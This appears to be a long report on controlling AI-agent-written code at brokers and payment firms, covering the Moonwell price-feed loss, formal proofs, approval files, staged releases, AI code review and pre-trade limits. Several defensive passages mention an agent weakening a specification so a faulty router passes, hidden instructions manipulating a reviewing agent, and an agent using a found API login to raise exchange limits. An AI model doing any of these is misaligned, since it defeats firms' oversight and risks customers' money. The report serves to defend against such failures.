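On 15 February 2026, Moonwell applied a routine change to its price feeds for several assets, including cbETH, a token worth about 1.12 units of the cryptocurrency ether. The dollar price of cbETH is that ratio multiplied by the dollar price of ether. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous article on a site that covers cryptocurrency losses, explains that the new configuration left out the multiplication. As a result, Moonwell's system listed a token that traded at about $2,200 at $1.12.

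Automated traders began liquidating loans immediately and took 1,096 of the tokens. Moonwell's risk manager noticed within four minutes and cut the borrowing limit almost to zero. But correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, so liquidations continued. The protocol was left with $1.78 million in unpaid loans. Moonwell's compensation proposal, as reported by The Cryptonomist (2026), put the net losses of about 181 borrowers at $2.68 million. The two figures can't be added together, because the second subtracts only the debt repaid in the liquidations, and borrowers kept the borrowed money that was never repaid.

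GitHub's Copilot, an AI tool, had reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. The change also passed human review, and 99.1 per cent of the votes in Moonwell's governance process were in favour. The automated tests included a check that the price was above zero, but a price of $1.12 meets that condition.

Nobody had written a test of whether the price was plausible. A test that failed the change if the new feed's price differed by more than 10 per cent from the old feed's would have caught the error. Moonwell had good reason to add one, because a different mispriced asset had cost it almost $3.7 million in November 2025, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Rekt also lists a $1.7 million loss in October.

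The loss became known as an AI failure because the record of the code change named Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. Rekt's evidence doesn't establish its conclusion that the AI made the error. Rekt attributes to Claude the above-zero test, a correction to how the code validated numbers, some error handling and the removal of an unused import. It then faults Claude for not noticing the missing multiplication, which is different from omitting it. Pashov, the security auditor who drew attention to Claude's involvement, also said that the person behind the AI makes the decisions and reviews the code.

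Mikko Ohtamaa, a software developer, gave Claude the same change and asked which price source was wrong. His question revealed that there was an error, a hint the original reviewers did not have. He argued that automated integration tests catch this kind of error whether a person or an AI writes the code. The OECD entry *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* classifies the event as an AI incident but acknowledges that a human developer could have made the same mistake. The entry is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

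The dispute matters for assigning blame, but the missing test would have caught the error in either case. Copilot and the human reviewers read the text of the change, where a missing multiplication is easy to overlook. Running the new feed and printing its price would have shown $1.12, which anyone familiar with the token would have questioned.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can show that an invariant always holds, whereas generated inputs can only show that it fails. The proof is a mathematical argument that a statement about a program is true for every input it covers, and a separate program called a proof checker verifies each step. For Example A, a proof could establish that the router never exceeds the parent quantity under any sequence of orders, fills and cancellations.

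Until recently, few firms could have afforded formal verification. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the small test programs that feed data into a library, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled processor and operating system.

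Within those bounds, the proofs show that the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). They don't show that a library returns the right answer. Knight's router could have avoided crashes and memory errors and still lost $460 million, because its problem was that it kept running. Proving that no assertion fails is more useful to a broker, because an engineer can write the quantity invariant into the router as an assertion, and the proof then covers the invariant too.

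Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Nobody needs to read the proof, which matters because proofs can be too long to read. Keles (2026) reports in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that Claude wrote a billion lines in a proof language called Rocq for the Anthropic project, or about 4 million lines for each entry point.

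There is little public evidence on how much work a proof would take for a broker or payments firm. The cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify the mathematics behind its VEIL system. Its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the work took one to two times as long as writing the paper about the system and uncovered a real bug. This is one company's account of one project, and a router that must deal with a dozen exchanges could be harder to describe precisely than a mathematical paper.

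Describing what the system should do is now the main difficulty. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do, and the assumptions behind it. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with such work, but other sources support the point. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes three tests of a proof, from weakest to strongest: whether the checker accepts it, whether it refers to a meaningful part of the specification, and whether the specification captures the real requirement. A proof of a rule that is defined as true for every input can pass the first two tests and still guarantee nothing.

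Subtler mistakes are more likely in practice. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for code that comes with proofs, includes a case in which OpenAI's o4-mini excluded valid inputs by writing "less than" where the specification needed "less than or equal to". An agent could make a similar mistake by specifying the router's behaviour only while the filled quantity is less than the parent quantity. The proof could be valid, but it would not apply once the order was full, which is when Knight's router began to go wrong. A specification that used the router's own fill count would have the same weakness as the faulty test in Example A.

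A proof's usefulness also depends on the system around the code. A proof about Knight's new function would have applied to only seven of the eight servers, because the eighth still ran the old code. At Moonwell, a proof that the price was always positive would have succeeded, just as the test did. And when a proof covers only the design, programmers can still implement the design wrongly, as Wayne points out.

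Proof is therefore most worthwhile for small, critical pieces of code that rarely change, such as the function that calculates how many shares remain to buy. A firm could let an agent write the proof, since the checker will catch its errors. Someone other than the agent should control the specification, along with the hidden tests, because an agent that can edit the specification could make a faulty router pass by weakening a single line.

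## Approving a change and releasing it in stages

After the tests, a person has to decide whether the change may go live. An approval file gives the approver the necessary facts in one place and gives the firm a record of what the approver knew.

### The approval file

The broker in Example A might use a file like this one for a change to its router:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Send part of an order to a fourth exchange when its price is better. The rules for when the router stops sending stay the same. |
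| Class of change | Live money |
| Test results | All required and hidden tests passed. In a replay of ten trading days, the new version handled 312 orders differently, all of them orders that the fourth exchange could have filled at a better price. |
| Build | Fingerprint of the tested package and its configuration |
| Limits in force | Pilot limits on securities, order rate and position, plus the $20 million capital threshold |
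| Way back | Switch off the fourth exchange. The previous version is safe to reinstall once no orders are open there. |
| Approver | Name, date and time, with the name of the engineer who instructed the agent |

The release tool should fill in the change's class, test results and build, so that nobody can make the change look safer than it is. An engineer writes the purpose and the rollback plan. FINRA suggests keeping a summary of each algorithm that supervisors and compliance staff can understand without first reading the code, and each change needs a similar summary. The purpose should also state what must stay the same, which the approver can check against the replay.

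An agent can draft these entries, but the approver should treat its description as a claim to check. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which every AI reviewer tested approved a faulty condition. A comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was meant to do. A human approver in a hurry could make the same mistake.

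The time of approval matters because staff dealing with an incident need to know what changed just before it. The engineer's name also matters to reviewers. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners how they review changes written by people and by AI. For changes written by AI, 29.3 per cent said unclear ownership was a reason to pause the review, compared with 14.6 per cent for changes written by people.

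### Reading a long change

An agent can write several thousand lines of code in an afternoon. If that code handles real money, it is usually best to send the change back and have the agent split it into parts that someone can read in full. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers had to accept or reject code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect, but the developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex.

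Some changes are long for harmless reasons, such as a renaming across hundreds of files, and a tool can confirm that the renaming altered nothing else. If a change is still too long to read in full, the reviewer should start with the parts most likely to cause a loss:

- code that decides when to send an order or payment, and when to stop
- checks and tests that the change removes or moves
- values that the program uses when data is missing
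- new or altered flags, message formats and configuration values
- new outside libraries

Knight's relocated counter, Citigroup's price of minus 1 and Moonwell's missing multiplication all fall under one of these headings. The reviewer should then work through a few critical cases by hand, such as an order that fills while the router is trying to cancel it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55.2 per cent said their own reasoning through such cases was enough evidence for an AI-written change, compared with 28.5 per cent for a human-written one. If they still had doubts, 43.9 per cent would block an AI-written change and 19.4 per cent a human-written one. These are questionnaire answers, and reviewers with forty changes waiting may be less careful.

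### Whether human reviewers keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company under this kind of pressure. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI tools in different months, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

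The company reached its target in the tenth month. By the researchers' more cautious estimate, AI use multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5, and the rest of the increase came from company-wide trends. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
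| Lines in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. That looks like rubber-stamping, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

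Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly. They add that these measures miss many defects and incidents, and that the company may have used AI for its safer changes.

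The result offers a broker little reassurance, because a firm reverses a change only after someone notices the fault. Citigroup's disabled duplicate check went unnoticed for four months, and Knight's runaway function went unnoticed for seven years. At the company in the study, the share of AI-written changes rose most steeply after November 2025, so such faults had only a few months to appear. The company also sells customer-support software, where a typical fault probably costs far less than one in an order router.

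Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how often agent-written changes are merged without review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories had no recorded review, though someone may have read them without recording it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculates a rate for each project, so that a few huge ones don't dominate, and finds that the median project merges almost nothing without review. Projects that do skip reviews skip them for 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests, 41 per cent of their refactoring (reorganising code without meaning to alter what it does) and 25 per cent of their bug fixes. Those priorities would be wrong for a router, because Knight's staff may well have thought of moving the fill counter in 2005 as refactoring.

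He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. A firm that sorts its changes into classes has already made that decision and can calculate its review capacity. If a careful review takes two hours and two qualified engineers can each spare ten hours a week, they can review about 40 live-money changes a month. If the agents produce 90, the other 50 must wait unless the firm trains more reviewers. The company in the study had a similar queue. At the peak, one in ten of the changes that received written human comments took more than about 114 hours from first edit to merging, and the company caught up mainly by letting other changes skip human review.

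A firm can also test its reviewers by occasionally planting a known fault in a change that the release tool will block from deployment, and recording whether the reviewer finds it.

### Review by a second AI model

AI reviewers can read every change within minutes, and they have improved quickly. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 bugs that people had found in 98 open-source projects, and gave AI reviewers the changes that had introduced them. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9 per cent of the bugs in its first five comments on each change. Its reviews cost about $3 and took about ten minutes each, on average. A model from five months earlier identified 47.7 per cent.

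Human reviewers had missed half of these bugs, and Opus 5 found 64.2 per cent of the ones they missed, which is a good reason to add an AI reviewer. The benchmark can't show that AI reviews better than people do, because the researchers chose the bugs so that human reviewers would score 50 per cent.

The reviewers did up to 25.5 per cent worse on 800 tasks from one large company's private code. They had more trouble with long changes, changes that mixed several kinds of edit, and bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. Only 22.8 per cent of the company's bugs were visible there, compared with 46.1 per cent in the open-source projects. A broker's router is probably more like the company's code than like the open-source projects. The server that Knight missed would not have appeared in the changed lines.

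A second model may also miss what the first one missed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification merely checks the code against itself, and that models from the same family share blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 28 per cent of bugs and their misses are unrelated, about 8 per cent get past both. If they miss the same bugs, 28 per cent still get past and the second review catches nothing more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often, but it covers older models and tasks other than code review.

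Having a model from another developer review the code may help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. The experiment was small, and Song excluded one set of reviews because of doubts about its records.

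The wrong AI reviewer can also make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model solved 116 programming problems, and another reviewed each solution and could rewrite it but not run it. Claude Opus 4.7's reviews raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that were correct from 71.6 to 89.7 per cent, but GPT-5.5's reviews lowered Claude's share from 91.4 to 82.8 per cent, breaking 13 correct solutions and repairing three. An AI reviewer should therefore comment on code that moves real money but not edit it, and a firm should test its chosen pair of models on its own past bugs before relying on them.

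False alarms are another problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed instructions can lead models to report errors in correct code, and people who see too many false warnings start dismissing all warnings. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. As a precaution, human reviewers can write down their own findings before they open the AI's.

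*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues instead that agents should replace human inspection. To reduce missed defects, it proposes requiring several agents, perhaps built on different models, to agree before a change goes ahead. It also acknowledges that instructions hidden in code can manipulate a reviewing agent. Agreement among agents may be enough for an internal web page, but for code that moves live money, the firm should let an AI reviewer block a change and not approve one. Yang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, though the case for it could look weaker in a year if the rate of change they measured continues.

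### Running the code that someone approved

An approval applies to one exact package. The build server can calculate a fingerprint of that package, a short string that changes if anything in the package changes, and save it in the approval file. Before live orders reach the new code, a program that the deploying agent can't alter should compare the fingerprint of the software on every server with the approved one.

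This program should take its list of servers from the firm's inventory of machines that can reach an exchange, because a check based on the deployment list would miss any server that the deployment missed. It must also examine the software running in memory, since a server with the new files on disk can keep running the old version until someone restarts it. The gateway can then refuse orders from any server that doesn't match, which would have stopped Knight's eighth server from trading. During a staged release the gateway has to accept two versions, so the firm must first test that both handle every type of order correctly.

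Engineers should remove unused code in its own release, before releasing the code that replaces it. They can first disable the old function and log every attempt to call it for, say, a month, then delete it if the log stays empty. An agent can search the repository for calls to the function, but that search won't find a customer whose system still sends the message that triggers it.

A new function needs a new flag, even if an old one seems unused. The firm can keep a list of retired flags and make the build fail when a change uses one. Each program should also reject any order with a flag it doesn't recognise. If Knight had followed both rules, the server it forgot to update would have rejected the 212 orders, and some customers would have complained.

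Everyone concerned should also be told about a release. The FCA counted this as good practice, according to Hogan Lovells' *FCA publishes observations following a multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*. Citigroup's traders were not told about the price-limit change of November 2020 beforehand.

### Starting small and growing

FINRA suggests enlarging a small pilot only as results are confirmed. The broker in Example A could plan four stages. The figures are illustrative, and the last column assumes that the position limit works and that selling costs 5 per cent.

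| Stage | Securities | Child orders per second | Position limit | Loss at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 5 | 1 | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Second | 50 | 25 | $1 million | $50,000 |
| Third | 500 | 100 | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Full | All | 500 | $20 million | $1 million |

The broker should write the criteria for advancing to the next stage before the pilot starts, when nobody is impatient to finish. It might require two full trading days at each stage, so that the code runs through the opening and closing auctions. Every fill must match the exchange's records, no order may break the quantity invariant, and someone must have explained every alert. The European Commission also calls for closer monitoring during this period. If an engineer or agent edits the code during the release, the new version starts again at the pilot stage, because the earlier results came from different software.

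### What a clean pilot proves

Suppose each order has the same probability *p* of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no errors in *n* orders is then:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

A pilot with no errors can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any error rate that would produce a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the probability of no errors in *n* cases, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, equal to 0.05 and solving for the error rate *p* gives almost exactly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

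After 3,000 clean orders, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. The true rate may be zero, but 3,000 orders are too few to rule out one bad order in a thousand, which at Example A's full rate of 500 orders a second is one every two seconds. The broker would need about 35 million clean orders to bring the bound down to one bad order per trading day of six and a half hours. That would take three trading days at the full rate, and a release running at the full rate is no longer a pilot.

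Even this bound is too low if the orders aren't independent. Child orders from the same parent pass through the same code with nearly the same data, so 3,000 child orders from 300 parents may provide little more evidence than 300 independent observations, which puts the bound at 1 per cent. Counting parent orders is safer. The calculation also doesn't cover the size of an error. At Knight, each faulty parent order led to almost 19,000 trades.

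Pilots are much better at catching common faults. In Example B, 2 per cent of replies arrive late and the new code pays those sellers twice. A pilot of 150 payouts has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one late reply, and on average it would produce three duplicates, costing $450. The firm would see the duplicates if it compared its instructions with the bank's records. The same pilot would not test how the code handles a dropped connection unless one occurred during the pilot. For rare faults like that one, and those that appear only at full volume, the firm has to rely on fault injection before the release and live limits afterwards.

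### When rollback is unsafe

Returning to the previous version is usually the cautious choice, but it can fail when the old code has to handle something the new code left behind, as happened at Knight.

**Changed data formats.** Suppose the new version of Example B's payout software stores amounts in cents, while the old version used dollars. The new version stores a $150 payout as 15,000. If the firm reinstalls the old version, that version will read the amount as $15,000, and a full day's payouts will total $300 million instead of $3 million.

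Rolling back a release can duplicate part of an open order. For example, the new router may have sent 400 shares of a 1,000-share order to an exchange and recorded them in a file that the old router doesn't use. After a rollback, the old router has no record of the 400 shares and orders them again, so the customer may end up with 1,400 shares.

If other systems changed along with the router, they may still send it messages in the new form after it is rolled back. The old code may reject these messages, which causes an outage, or misinterpret them, which can lose money.

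A firm can avoid most format problems by making the change in two releases. The first reads both formats but still writes the old one. The second starts writing the new format, and if it fails, the firm can go back to the first, which reads both. If orders are open when the firm rolls back, it should stop the router, cancel those orders, get the exchange's confirmation and correct its own records before starting the old version, which should begin at pilot size.

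To find out whether a rollback works, the tester runs the new version in the test environment for a while, reinstalls the old one on the same data and checks the invariants again. FINRA suggests archiving old versions of the code so that the firm can retrieve them, but the firm also needs the matching configuration and libraries. If the rollback test fails, the approval file should warn against reinstalling the old version and give another way to undo the change, such as a switch that turns off the new function and leaves the rest of the new code running.

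## Limits on orders before they reach the market

A faulty change can pass its tests, a careful review and a pilot. After that, only the broker's pre-trade controls can stop the change from sending bad orders to the market. These controls are automatic checks that can reject an order before it leaves the broker. Each check catches some faults and misses others, so a broker needs several.

### The checks and their formulas

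NYSE (2025) describes the optional checks that the New York Stock Exchange and its sister markets offer to brokers. A broker can build similar checks itself, and most of the formulas below resemble the exchange's. The parent-quantity check applies the invariant from the router's tests to live orders. The last column applies each check, with illustrative limits, to Example A, in which a faulty router sends 500 orders a second, each worth $5,000.

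| Check | Refuse the order if | Fault it catches | Result in Example A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price band | Its price is worse than the reference price by more than a set percentage | Mistyped or out-of-date price | Passes, because each price is fair |
| Order size | Quantity × price exceeds a cap, or quantity exceeds a set share of daily volume | Extra zeros | Passes, because each order is small |
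| Basket value | The sum of quantity × price over the whole basket exceeds a cap | Units mistaken for dollars | Not relevant |
| Duplicates | It matches a set number of orders from the past few seconds | Retry loop | Stops the router after 20 identical orders, or 0.04 seconds |
| Message rate | Messages in the past few seconds exceed a cap | Runaway loop | Passes, because 500 a second is the router's normal top speed |
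| Parent quantity | Filled + open + this order exceeds the parent order | Router that keeps buying | Stops the first excess order |
| Position | Position + open orders on the same side + this order exceeds a cap for that security | Build-up in one security | Stops at $2 million, or 0.8 seconds, if all the orders are for one security |
| Firm-wide exposure | All long and short positions + all open orders + this order exceeds a cap | Build-up across many securities | Stops at $10 million, or 4 seconds |
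| Restricted securities | The security is on a banned list, or missing from a permitted one | Wrong or forbidden security | Passes |

#### Price and size

A price band usually takes its reference price from the best quote on the other side of the market. NYSE's default band for shares is 10 per cent for prices up to $25, 5 per cent up to $50 and 3 per cent above that, with a minimum of 15 cents. The SEC's example of an error that needs this check is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a cap on value would block both or neither, and a cap on quantity would be more likely to block the intended order.

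A faulty router's own orders can also move the reference price. Ten purchases that each raise the price by 2 per cent all pass a 3 per cent band, but together they raise it by 22 per cent. FINRA suggests comparing later child orders with the price at the time the router sent the first one.

Price bands often have gaps outside normal trading hours. NYSE's check skips orders for its own listed shares that arrive before the opening auction. If there is no quote during the main session, the check uses the last sale and then the previous day's close, but in the early and late sessions it lets the order through. At Goldman Sachs in 2013, the price checks on options allowed a much wider range of prices before the opening than during the day. The SEC found that bands like the daytime ones would have stopped thousands of the erroneous $1 orders. A broker's own check should cover every session and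 refuse an order when there is no reference price.

An order-size limit works better as a percentage of daily trading volume than as a fixed number of shares, because 50,000 shares is a trivial order in one company and a week's trading in another. NYSE uses a 20-day average. A newly listed stock has no trading history, so the exchange assumes a volume of 10,000 shares a day, which keeps the limit tight until real figures are available. Citigroup used a price of minus 1 in place of missing data, which had the opposite effect and hid the error.

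A cap on basket value, which Citigroup's London desk lacked, has to apply where the basket is put together, because orders reach the gateway one by one and the first may trade before the last arrives. The closest equivalent at the gateway is a cap on the total value of orders from one source over a few seconds.

#### Duplicates and message rate

NYSE's duplicate check compares each order with the previous one on the same side. If the security, price and quantity all match, a counter goes up by one; otherwise it returns to one. This works for a loop in a single security, but if a faulty router alternates between two, the counter never passes one. Knight's router was trading in 154 securities. A broker's own check should keep a separate count for each security.

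Some identical orders are legitimate. A router may split an order for 1,000 shares into ten identical orders of 100, and firms warned the SEC in 2010 that a duplicate check could reject orders like these. The SEC left brokers some flexibility and told them to consider the type of customer and its trading history when they set the check. The parent-quantity check avoids the problem because it permits identical orders as long as they don't add up to more than the customer asked for.

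The effect of a rate limit depends on which orders it counts. NYSE counts both refused and accepted orders, and accepts orders again once the count falls below the limit, so a router that keeps sending at full speed should stay blocked. If a broker's version counted only accepted orders, a limit of 100 a second would let Example A's router continue at 100 orders, or $500,000, a second until someone noticed.

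#### Positions and exposure

An exposure check must count open orders, because fills take time to report. If the broker in Example A counts only fills, and the reports arrive two seconds late, the router will have sent another $5 million of orders by the time the count reaches $10 million. Knight's position limits ignored open orders, according to the SEC. In 2010 the SEC had rejected a commenter's request to count only completed trades, because exposure can build up quickly.

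For strategies in which few orders trade, it did allow a broker to discount its open orders according to the likelihood that they will fill, if the broker has a reasonable model and keeps checking its accuracy. The discount is risky for new code. If a broker expects one order in ten to fill, a $10 million limit allows $100 million of open orders, and all of them might fill in a sudden price move. Until a firm knows how often a changed router's orders trade, it should count those orders in full.

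The total must add the sizes of long and short positions together instead of offsetting them. At Knight, the difference between the two was only $350 million, about 5 per cent of their sum.

NYSE's "gross credit" limit, described in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2024), instead adds up the day's purchases and sales and counts both as positive. A sale therefore increases the total even when it closes a position. This catches pointless trading that leaves no position. The bot described earlier, which turned over a $50,000 account 500 times, would have bought and sold almost $40 million of shares. But a busy firm reaches a large total through ordinary business, so its daily limit has to be much looser than its limit on exposure.

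#### Restricted securities

A list of banned securities blocks orders that the firm or its customer may not place. For agent-written code, a list of permitted securities is safer, because a change that mixes up two ticker symbols could pick a share that nobody thought to ban. A permitted list also lets the firm enforce a pilot in five securities. NYSE allows at most 200 individually configured shares at a time under one trading identifier, so a longer list has to be kept in the broker's own systems.

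### Where the checks must sit

These checks belong after the last program that can create an order. That's usually the router, but some gateways resend orders after a lost connection, and then the checks have to come after the resending code as well.

The limits should also run in a separate process, meaning a program with its own memory, login and releases. Citigroup's duplicate check was part of the router, so a change to the router could disable it. If the check is a separate program that the agent's identity can't write to, a faulty change the agent makes to the router can't alter the limits. The separate program should hold the only credentials and the only network route to the exchange, so that the router can't bypass it and orders stop if it crashes.

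Like the tests, the check needs figures from outside the router. It needs fills from the exchange's reports and parent quantities from the order management system.

Passing each order to a separate program for checking adds a small delay, which matters to some trading firms because they compete on speed. Such a firm might keep the simple per-order checks inside its trading program and track only the running totals separately. This is a reasonable compromise when engineers write the code and rarely change it, but a poor one when an agent edits it every week.

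A check that runs alongside the order path instead of in it always acts slightly late. NYSE built its gross credit check this way and warns that one or more orders over the limit may trade before the block takes effect. In Example A, each millisecond of delay lets through another $2,500 of orders, so a tenth of a second adds $250,000 of exposure. That may be acceptable for an exchange's second layer of protection, but not for a broker's main one. SEC staff have ruled out controls that send a bad order and then quickly try to cancel it, because the rule requires the broker to prevent the order's entry.

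Firms with several gateways have a further problem because each gateway tracks only its own orders. The SEC accepts separate limits for each exchange if they add up to the overall limit. A broker with a $10 million limit and four exchanges could allow $2.5 million on each, but it may not transfer one exchange's unused allowance to another. This approach is simple and safe, but it blocks good orders on days when most trading happens on one exchange. The alternative is a single shared count that every gateway checks. FINRA has found firms that relied too heavily on separate systems and didn't look at the total.

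Exchange checks are a useful second layer of protection against faults in agent-written code because another organisation wrote them, and no fault in the broker's software can switch them off. The broker still needs its own checks because an exchange can't count the broker's activity on other markets.

The credentials for these checks need as much protection as trading credentials. Users of NYSE's web page can have view-only access to the limits, but according to the exchange's guide, every API account can also change limits and lift blocks. A coding agent that found an API login in a settings file could raise the exchange's limits without touching the broker's code.

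### Example A with different limits

Assume that every order fills and all the orders are purchases, so that no sale reduces the position. Exposure after *t* seconds is then:

*500 × $5,000 × t = $2.5 million × t*

The table applies Knight's loss ratio of 6.9 per cent to several hard blocks on exposure, including one set at $40 million, the broker's entire capital.

| Hard block | Time to reach it | Orders sent | Loss | Share of capital |
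|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.4 seconds | 200 | $69,000 | 0.2% |
| $10 million | 4 seconds | 2,000 | $0.69 million | 1.7% |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | 4,000 | $1.38 million | 3.5% |
| $40 million | 16 seconds | 8,000 | $2.76 million | 6.9% |
| $200 million | 80 seconds | 40,000 | $13.8 million | 34.5% |
| None, and staff stop the router after two minutes | | 60,000 | $20.7 million | 51.8% |

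The $10 million block reduces a loss that could put the broker out of business to about $0.7 million. That estimate uses Knight's ratio, which comes from a position hundreds of times larger. Large positions tend to cost more per dollar to sell, so the estimate is probably too high unless the shares are thinly traded.

A $200 million block would be a hard limit on exposure, but it would still let the router run for 80 seconds and lose a third of the capital. Merrill Lynch's limits on single orders were also too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, so an order for three months' normal volume would have passed. Merrill caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, including 99 per cent falls in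 two companies' shares that reversed within seconds, and paid a $12.5 million penalty.

Merrill Lynch's limits blocked any order that exceeded them. A lawyer's summary, SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, reports that most of one business unit's limits were $250 million and between 5 and 25 million shares per order. After the investigation began, Merrill cut some of the 25-million-share limits to 50,000 shares, which suggests the business had never needed the higher limit.

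Lowering the per-order limit doesn't help in Example A, because even a $6,000 limit would allow every order the router sent. Markets Media's *Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* reports the exchanges' related criticism that some Merrill desks' per-order limits were too high to be expected to work without other controls.

### Setting the level

The broker can start from the peaks in its normal trading. If its highest gross exposure in the past year, including open orders, was $6 million, a $10 million limit would leave room for exposure two-thirds above that peak. The broker should then run the year's orders through the proposed limits and count the legitimate orders that would have been rejected. FINRA also recommends considering how much of each security is available to trade and how long that supply takes to recover after a large order.

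Refusing good orders costs money, because customers miss prices and may take their business elsewhere. Suppose a $5 million limit would interrupt ordinary trading twice a month at a cost of $3,000 each time, or $72,000 a year. Compared with the $10 million limit, it would save $345,000 each time a fault like Example A's occurred. The tighter limit is therefore worth having only if the broker expects such a fault more than about once in five years. Nobody has good figures for how often agent-written changes to a router cause one, so the broker has to guess. A new release is a good reason to guess high and start with the tighter limit.

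#### Hard and soft blocks

A soft block depends on somebody reading the warning and thinking about it. That can work for orders that traders enter by hand. For example, a broker might put a soft block at $1 million and a hard block at $4 million on a trader's order. FINRA describes firms that give staff written steps for handling a warning, make them record why they released the order, and have a supervisor review the reasons separately.

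Every limit on a router's output should be hard, because no person is reading the warnings when a router sends 500 orders a second. A program that meets a soft block will either stop, as it would at a hard block, or dismiss the warning automatically, which makes the block useless.

The SEC also suggests early warnings as exposure nears a threshold. In Example A, a warning at 80 per cent of the $10 million limit would arrive 0.8 seconds before the block. That is too little time to help with a fast fault, but on a busy day the warning gives staff time to decide whether ordinary business needs a higher limit.

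#### Temporary increases

The broker may want $15 million of room on predictably busy days, such as when a major share index changes its members. SEC staff also allow a firm to raise a threshold after orders have hit it, as long as the firm follows its procedures and records the reasons.

An increase can stay in place after it is no longer needed, as happened with Citigroup's price-move control. Each increase should have an expiry time, when the program that applies the limit automatically restores the usual figure. FINRA suggests testing this automatic return along with the other controls. The program can also refuse any increase above a fixed ceiling, such as twice the usual limit.

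Raising a limit that has just blocked a stream of orders needs the most caution, because the block may be right. In Example A, an extra $10 million of room would last four seconds. In 2013, Goldman's systems had blocks that shut off outgoing options orders when messages came too fast. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that an employee who monitored the trading systems lifted them by hand, believing that he had the authority, and nobody objected. The firm sent about 16,000 mispriced orders. A block that one person can lift in the mistaken belief that they have the authority is closer to a soft block.

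The one good reason to let orders through after a breach is that the broker has to be able to sell what the faulty router bought. An exposure check can permit orders that reduce a position, as long as it counts sell orders already open. Otherwise, a faulty router could keep selling until the broker was short. Under a daily limit like NYSE's, sales also count toward the total, so the broker would have to raise the limit before selling there.

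### Checking each order by machine proof

Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, proposes a stricter gateway for AI trading agents. It sends an order only if a proof checker has verified that the order complies with the firm's rules. The design uses Lean 4, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and Aristotle, an AI model from Harmonic that writes Lean proofs.

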